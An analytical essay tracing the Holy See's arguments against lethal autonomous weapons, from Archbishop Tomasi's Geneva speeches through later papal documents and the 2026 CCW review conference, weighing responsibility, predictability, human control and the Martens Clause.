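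Responsibility is hardest to assign when a weapon passes every test and then attacks a wedding for reasons nobody foresaw. There may be no crime if nobody intended the deaths or was reckless about them, but the same is true when a guided bomb goes astray because a fin has stuck. Belarus's delegate illustrated the gap in responsibility with a pensioner who puts her cat in the microwave, presumably because she then blames the manufacturer. States could close much of this gap by making whoever deploys the weapon liable for its malfunctions, whether or not anyone was at fault. They could also require the weapon to keep a log, which may be better evidence than a soldier's memory. Impunity is therefore a reason to change the rules on liability, and a ban is only one way to deal with it. As Mauri points out, the Holy See would still object to the weapons even if states could assign responsibility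 correctly.

Tomasi also said that judging a person's responsibility means asking what the person intended, and he cited the principle of double effect. Under this principle, an act with a foreseen bad effect can be permissible only if, among other conditions, the person doesn't intend that effect. For example, a pilot who bombs a missile launcher parked beside a school may foresee that children could die without intending their deaths. Tomasi argued that robotics has nothing that corresponds to intention. If a machine selects the launcher as a target, there seems to be no intention to examine.

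A bomb has no intentions either, so we examine the pilot's. We can likewise examine the intentions of the officer who released the autonomous weapon. He intended to destroy launchers and foresaw that some of them might be near civilians. But he never weighed destroying a particular launcher against harming a particular school, because he knew about neither. Double effect therefore shows that the weighing is missing, whereas Tomasi suggested that the intention was. Better software could estimate the harm, though Lambert would deny that an estimate is a judgment.

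In its paper, the mission extended this concern from officers to governments. Leaders dazzled by fast machines may stop making their own decisions, to the point where "the decider decides not to decide anymore". More reliable machines make this more likely, because a minister will find it harder to overrule a system that is usually right.

### Programs without a guarantee

Tomasi said that an armed robot should be used only if its user is sure it will never do anything the user has forbidden. He said nobody can give an absolute assurance of this, citing bugs, hacking and certain "logical limitations" established by the theory of algorithms.

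He didn't name a theorem, but he probably meant a family of results that goes back to Alan Turing. In 1936 Turing proved that no single method can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. Later mathematicians extended the result to most other questions about what a program will eventually do. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, and they do so for some railway and aircraft software, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program.

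An engineer might prove, for example, that a simple weapon never fires outside given coordinates, as long as its navigation is accurate, but not that it never fires on a civilian, because nobody can define "civilian" in terms of what a sensor measures. This difficulty supports Tomasi's conclusion better than the logical limits do. Darren Ansell, one of the experts at the meeting, gave more ordinary reasons for doubt, including missing requirements, wrong code, inadequate testing and unexpected use.

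Machines that learn are even harder to vouch for, because nobody wrote their rules and nobody can simply read them off. This creates a tension in the Holy See's case, since the mission objected both to rigid machines, which can't go beyond their rules, and to flexible ones, which might. The systems that come closest to prudence are also the hardest to predict in detail. A defender of the weapons could fairly object that no machine would pass both tests, though the mission would probably be satisfied with that result.

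Soldiers wouldn't pass both tests either, because although they are flexible, no officer can guarantee that they will never do what he has forbidden. The mission called it "fundamentally immoral" to use a weapon whose behavior we cannot completely control. Taken literally, this would condemn artillery, since shells sometimes land short. The US delegation asked only for design and testing that minimize failures, which is at least a standard an army could meet.

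Lambert again answers that people understand the rules they break, but that doesn't make them more predictable. A better reply is that soldiers mostly make their own mistakes, whereas every copy of a faulty program has the same fault, and a hacker who gets into one weapon may get into all of them. Engineers could reduce that risk with varied software and small fleets. A soldier also knows he can be put on trial. That difference will remain however good the machines become, so the arguments about prudence and predictability both depend on the one about responsibility.

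### From "meaningful" to "effective"

The Holy See did not coin "meaningful human control", the phrase that came to organize the debate. On 14 November 2013, the day of Tomasi's drone speech, Article 36 (2013), a British disarmament group, urged the same delegates to consider how to define "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It had also circulated a memorandum on how to structure the discussion. Tomasi did not use the phrase "meaningful human control" in his speeches of May 2014 and April 2015. In the first he asked for "meaningful human involvement" and "meaningful human intervention", and in the second he objected to weapons that escape "effective" control.

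Wareham counts 18 states that had already expressed interest in meaningful human control in the opening debate of April 2015, three days before Tomasi spoke. But France found the phrase too vague, India said that its doubts had deepened, and the United States preferred to talk about human judgment. Even Pakistan, which wanted a ban, said it was confused. Switzerland's delegation remarked that words like "meaningful", "effective" and "adequate" have no meaning by themselves, a caution that also applied to the Holy See.

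The Holy See was an early supporter of meaningful human control, but there is little sign that it spread the phrase. It mainly contributed moral reasons for wanting a person in the decision. Catholic writers have since adopted the phrase. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, an essay on the Red Cross blog, the Jesuit Owuamanam (2026) argues that no autonomous system should select and attack a human being without meaningful human control. The Holy See's diplomats still vary the wording. In February 2026 they asked states to retain "human control and judgement in the use of force", according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

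Lambert treats the change of adjective as trivial, writing that "meaningful" refers to "effective". The change of noun, from involvement to control, matters more. A person who controls a machine may only be able to stop it, without taking part in the decision as involvement requires. Lawyers already used "effective control" for a commander's real power to prevent or punish crimes by his troops, which he can have without choosing any of their targets. So the 2015 wording might allow weapons that the 2014 wording rules out.

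### A weapon with a fixed program

Suppose an army launches a small armed aircraft that circles over a marked valley for eight hours and dives at any vehicle whose shape and heat match one model of rocket launcher. Engineers fixed that signature before the launch, the program cannot learn or alter itself, and nobody can recall the aircraft. The example is plausible, since the United States had mentioned missiles with an autonomous mode in 2013.

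The aircraft does not meet the principle Tomasi set out in 2014, because no person takes part in deciding to kill this launcher's crew at this moment.

The aircraft may nevertheless be permissible under the conclusions of the 2015 paper. The mission wanted to ban weapons that combine lethal capacity with a possible loss of effective control, and said explicitly that autonomy itself was not the target. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that can innovate, by adopting behavior that its user has neither foreseen nor prescribed. The aircraft can't do that. It stays over the valley and attacks whatever matches the signature. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, likewise does not count pre-programmed systems as LAWS if their action is totally predictable. Lambert, too, calls for a ban on "innovative" machines, meaning those whose programming or learning has escaped human supervision.

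Other passages in the same paper point the opposite way. The mission wrote that any lethal weapon must remain under "absolute human supervision", and an aircraft that nobody can recall is not under such supervision. It also extended the ban to automatic weapons that might escape control. Although the aircraft's program is fixed, conditions in the valley can change. In the sixth hour a family may take shelter behind the launcher, or a farmer may drive past in a truck of the same shape. The aircraft would then work exactly as designed and do something its user would have forbidden. Even if that never happens, people in the valley have to live beneath it. The mission recalled the dread caused by the sound of German V-1 flying bombs, and thought that machines permanently overhead could traumatize civilians even if their use was lawful.

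The narrower reading fits the passages that define the ban, and a government that wanted to keep the aircraft could quote them. The demand for absolute supervision comes earlier, in the discussion of unpredictable machines, and the mission did not repeat it in its conclusions. But only the broader reading is consistent with what Tomasi had said in 2014, which he never withdrew. Under that reading, the ban would also cover many weapons that armed forces already use, such as torpedoes that find their own targets after launch. In April 2016 the mission moved towards the broader reading by including the power to switch off a weapon's autonomous mode at any time in its definition of control.

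## What later Vatican documents kept and changed, 2016 to 2026

Tomasi left Geneva in February 2016, and Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič took over the mission. On 7 April the mission submitted a working paper to the CCW called "Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems". The Caritas in Veritate Foundation volume prints it right after the 2014 speech and the 2015 ethics paper. Given the timing, the staff probably began work on it while Tomasi was still there.

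In 2015 the mission asked for a ban on weapons that escape "effective" control, but left unclear when a weapon does so. In 2016 it repeated the call for a ban and set three conditions for what it now called "significant" control. Someone must supervise the weapon and be able to switch off its autonomous operation at any time. The users must fully know the environment in which it will work. They must fully know how it will behave.

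These conditions rule out the fixed-program aircraft that hunts rocket launchers over a valley. Its engineers can say how it will react to any given shape and heat, but nobody can call it back or know who will drive into the valley over the next eight hours. The army could solve the first problem by adding a radio link and making the aircraft fly home if the enemy jams the link. It could solve the second only by cutting the flight to a few minutes or sending the aircraft somewhere empty.

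The word "fully" makes the test very hard to pass. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles comes close, since sailors can turn it off and see most of what is around them, but they don't know everything on the water. Infantry officers don't fully know the village they send their men into either. The mission wanted a prohibition, so a test that nearly every self-targeting weapon fails suited its purpose, though armies that own such weapons were unlikely to accept it.

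Jurkovič addressed the CCW's experts four days after the paper. The headline of Vatican Radio's *Permanent Observer* (2016) gave his warning that autonomous weapons bring false security. Tomasi had said something similar about arms in general in Dublin in 2008.

### The Martens Clause

From about 2018 the Holy See also tried to ground its moral objection in existing law, through the Martens Clause. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. It says that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people whom no specific treaty rule covers. A version appears in the CCW's preamble, so every state in the talks had already accepted it. In March 2019 Jurkovič asked the experts how autonomous weapons could ever respond to those principles and dictates, as McIntyre reported for Catholic News Service.

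Mauri thinks the clause may give legal standing to the claim that autonomous killing is morally unacceptable. No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets, and the clause was written for such gaps. If letting a machine kill offends humanity or the public conscience, that offense has legal weight even when the machine obeys the rules on distinction and proportionality. This would help with the problem Mauri had found in the appeal to mercy, which is that no existing rule obliges anyone to spare a lawful target.

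The usual objection is that the Martens Clause creates no prohibition by itself. Under the clause, a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it, but the clause does not forbid any particular weapon. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice affirmed that the clause applies and still found no comprehensive ban on those weapons in treaty or custom. The clause is therefore unlikely to outlaw drones either. States can still use it to interpret existing rules and as a reason to write new ones. That was nearly all the Holy See needed, since it was already asking for a treaty.

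The argument also depends on knowing what the public conscience is. In a 2024 statement the Holy See cited a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that April, and others like it, as signs of an "ever-growing 'conscience publique'". But people who attend such conferences are hardly representative of the public. The argument also suits the Holy See less well than it may seem to, because if voters got used to autonomous weapons, the Martens Clause would count for less, but the Holy See would still consider the weapons just as wrong.

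### From diplomats to popes

Jurkovič kept up Tomasi's case for acting early. In November 2018 he told the CCW's parties that now was the time to keep LAWS from becoming "the reality of tomorrow's warfare", according to Catholic Online's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018). By August 2021 the mission was describing weapons that were much closer to use. Catholic Review quotes its warning that swarms of "kamikaze" mini drones over cities might pick the wrong targets because they had learned from too few examples. This warning fits modern software better than the 2015 complaint that machines can't break their own rules, but it is an argument about performance, which engineers could answer with more data.

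That December the CCW held its sixth review conference, a meeting held about every five years at which the parties can set a new course. The Holy See said it was disappointed by the experts' minimal progress and asked for a legally binding instrument, according to Zengarini (2021), in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*. Its working paper was called "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems". The expert group itself used the phrase "normative and operational framework", which is much milder than the "prohibition" in the 2016 title. The Holy See still wanted a ban, but it had started to use the wording of the states it needed to persuade.

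Pope Francis had by then taken up the subject himself, saying in a video address to the UN General Assembly in September 2020 that lethal autonomous weapons "irreversibly alter the nature of warfare". In June 2024 he asked the leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, to ban the use of these weapons. He told them that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", a line that Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) quotes.

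Meanwhile, the Holy See's diplomats added a call for a moratorium. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, its foreign minister, asked in September 2023 for treaty talks and "a moratorium on them pending the conclusion of negotiations", according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023). Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, by then the permanent observer in Geneva, repeated the call in August 2024. Christof Heyns had recommended national moratoria in 2013. A state can declare a national moratorium without waiting for a treaty, though its rivals can ignore it.

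Balestrero also told the experts in March 2024 that machines are "objects and not subjects" and "cannot truly think, feel, decide, or be held accountable", according to Vatican News' *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). This comes close to conceding Heller's point that autonomous weapons don't decide anything. If machines can't decide, nobody can hand a decision over to them, and the machine Francis described, which chooses to take a life, doesn't exist. The Holy See can still object, but on the ground that nobody has decided about the person the weapon kills.

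In January 2025 the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial intelligence that deals mostly with subjects other than weapons. *Antiqua et Nova* calls LAWS a "cause for grave ethical concern" because they lack the human capacity for moral judgment, and it repeats Francis's request for a ban on their use. The reasoning was familiar, but it now appeared in a teaching document for Catholics everywhere. That May the Holy See (2025) told the UN in New York that it strongly supported a legally binding instrument prohibiting LAWS.

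Pope Leo XIV went further in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, which the Vatican released on 25 May 2026. In the passage Human Rights Watch quoted, he ruled out leaving a decision to kill to "opaque or automated processes" and required "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Tomasi had used the word "effective" in 2015. "Self-aware" appears to require that the person in control knows he is making a decision about a life, which would exclude an operator who approves targets as fast as a screen presents them. Tomasi had complained about such hollow approval in 2013. "Opaque" extends the principle beyond autonomous weapons to software that recommends targets without showing its reasons, even though a person fires the weapon.

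### The paper for the 2026 review conference

According to Crux, the Holy See had already renewed its call for a moratorium in February 2026, when Monsignor Daniel Pacho addressed the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva. On 30 October Leo wrote on X that artificial intelligence must be "disarmed". Silverman (2026) reports in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* that Leo urged the states about to meet in Geneva to move towards banning LAWS. The Holy See's working paper for that meeting, the CCW's seventh review conference, is UN document CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, dated 19 November.

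The Holy See asked states to observe a moratorium on developing and using LAWS while they negotiate. It also asked them to conclude a binding instrument with "a clear and specific prohibition" on two kinds of system, as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*: those that target human beings and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". The instrument would regulate the remaining systems, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed a similar division in 2021.

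Most of the Holy See's reasons were similar to Tomasi's. In *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*, Payne (2026) reports its argument that machines can only calculate, while moral judgment also takes conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of other people as persons. The Holy See added that AI had made war faster and more impersonal, partly by reducing victims to data, and that it cut decision-makers off from the human consequences. According to InfoVaticana, the Holy See also said that distinction and proportionality call for unique and irreplaceable human virtues. This repeats Tomasi's overreach of 2014, since a machine that reliably told soldiers from farmers would be applying distinction well, whether or not it had any virtues.

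The Holy See also warned that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could set off rapid and uncontrollable escalation. For example, if two navies let software defend their patrol boats, one boat might turn sharply to avoid a rock, and the other side's program might classify the turn as an attack and fire. The first side's program would fire back, and several boats could be burning before any officer had time to phone the other side, even if both programs followed their instructions perfectly. This argument should interest military powers more than the other arguments do, because it concerns their own ships and doesn't depend on any view about conscience.

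It fits the proposed prohibition badly, though. The boats' software targets other boats, and the navies could have switched it on without expecting accidental casualties. The moratorium would cover such systems, but once a treaty replaced it, any limits on them would depend on the rules for weapons the treaty still allowed.

The paper doesn't take a position on whether war can be just. InfoVaticana notes that Cardinal Michael Czerny said the same week that Leo considers just war theory superseded. The Holy See's diplomats kept their arguments within humanitarian law, which is written on the assumption that soldiers will kill, and asked that the decision to kill be made by a person who can answer for it.

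### The aircraft over the valley, ten years on

The moratorium would ground the fixed-program aircraft until states agreed on a treaty. The 2026 wording is less clear than the 2016 conditions about whether the aircraft could fly after that.

The weapon attacks a model of vehicle, so on a narrow reading it doesn't target human beings. But the launcher's crew will still die, and their deaths aren't accidental, because the army knows that launchers have crews. The specific prohibition therefore doesn't cover the crew as either targets or accidental victims, although Tomasi objected in 2014 to deaths like theirs, which no person had decided on. A treaty could close this gap by treating any vehicle with people in it as a human target, but the military powers would refuse because that would rule out autonomous attacks on almost every crewed tank, ship and aircraft.

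The family sheltering behind the launcher and the farmer in a similar truck are better protected. If people live in the valley, the army can expect accidents, so the prohibition applies. The wording is close to the proportionality rule, which concerns attacks "expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", but the Holy See left out the condition that the loss must be excessive, so on its face one expected accidental death is enough for the prohibition to apply.

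However, "expected" needs a definition. An army that launches one aircraft over a thinly populated valley may expect no accidents, but if it launches five thousand, some are nearly certain. A treaty would have to specify whether the test applies to each flight or to the whole program, and a government that wanted to keep the aircraft would choose to apply it to each flight.

In 2016 the mission asked whether people controlled the weapon, whereas the 2026 prohibition depends on what the weapon aims at and whom it is likely to hit. States will find that easier to negotiate, because they can rule out a recognizable group of weapons without first agreeing on what control means. But a weapon that no human controls can fall outside the prohibition. The Holy See still demanded effective human control elsewhere in the paper, and presumably wanted the rules for permitted weapons to ensure it.

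### What the conference decided

A coalition of 50 states, led by Ireland and including France, Germany and Brazil, wanted the conference to order negotiations. The coalition proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules. The US government largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law. Britain did not join the Irish statement.

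The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties could block the plan for a binding protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, followed the drafting closely. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that by Thursday evening all the operative parts of the plan were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The Holy See's paper was dated that same Thursday, too late to influence much of the draft.

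The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran into the early hours of Saturday. Supporters of a treaty first accepted "an instrument" in place of "protocol", then accepted that it could have both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three the text contained neither. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

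The Holy See did not get a moratorium, a prohibition or a promise of binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but said the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told AFP that the next stage should work out which weapons IHL forbids and which it allows under regulation. The Holy See had asked for this division between prohibited and regulated weapons.

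The word "elaborate" doesn't necessarily rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by Russia itself, that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a treaty. But the CCW mandate names only an instrument, not a convention. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to seek it outside the CCW, as Norway, the Holy See and others did with cluster munitions.

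### Tracing Tomasi's influence

Later popes and diplomats agreed with Tomasi, but this is weak evidence that he influenced them, because he and they drew on the same Catholic teaching about human dignity and moral responsibility. Francis could have concluded from that teaching that a machine should not choose to kill someone, even without Tomasi's speech in Geneva.

Repeated phrases are better evidence, because doctrine doesn't dictate wording. In May 2014 Tomasi warned that removing people from lethal decisions "may irreversibly alter the nature of warfare". Catholic Online attributes the same concern to the Holy See in 2018, Francis used nearly the same words in 2020, and Balestrero repeated them in August 2024. In the 2026 paper the Holy See wrote that AI weapons have "profoundly altered the nature of warfare", according to Spirit FM's *Holy See to UN weapons conference*. This wording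 treats the change as having already happened and drops "irreversibly", perhaps because those who ask for a moratorium want to believe the change can still be reversed.

A second borrowing is less likely to be a coincidence. Tomasi said in 2014 that moral reasoning is "more than simply a collection of algorithms", and that the human qualities it needs are "neither replaceable nor programmable". In 2021 the Holy See's representative in Geneva said that the human capacity for moral judgment is "more than a complex collection of algorithms". He added that it cannot be "replaced by, or programmed into, a machine", as quoted in National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*. The two ideas appear together in almost the same words, so somebody at the mission very likely worked from the 2014 text. Francis used a close version in his peace message for 2024, and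 *Antiqua et Nova* quotes part of that message.

The phrases show the influence of a text. Nobody has named the person who drafted the 2014 speech, and a different ambassador might have read out the same pages. Some of the people around the mission also stayed the same, including Dominique Lambert, who was still in contact with it in 2026. This continuity could carry arguments forward without anyone thinking of Tomasi.

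Later Vatican documents rarely cite Tomasi directly. The Holy See's 2024 statement footnotes its own 2021 working paper, and Vatican diplomats more often quote popes, including lines that may have originated with the Holy See's diplomats in Geneva. The 2026 prohibition draws more on the Red Cross's proposal than on anything Tomasi said. Outside the Vatican, the Catholic bishops of England and Wales still quoted the 2014 text as a statement of the Church's position.
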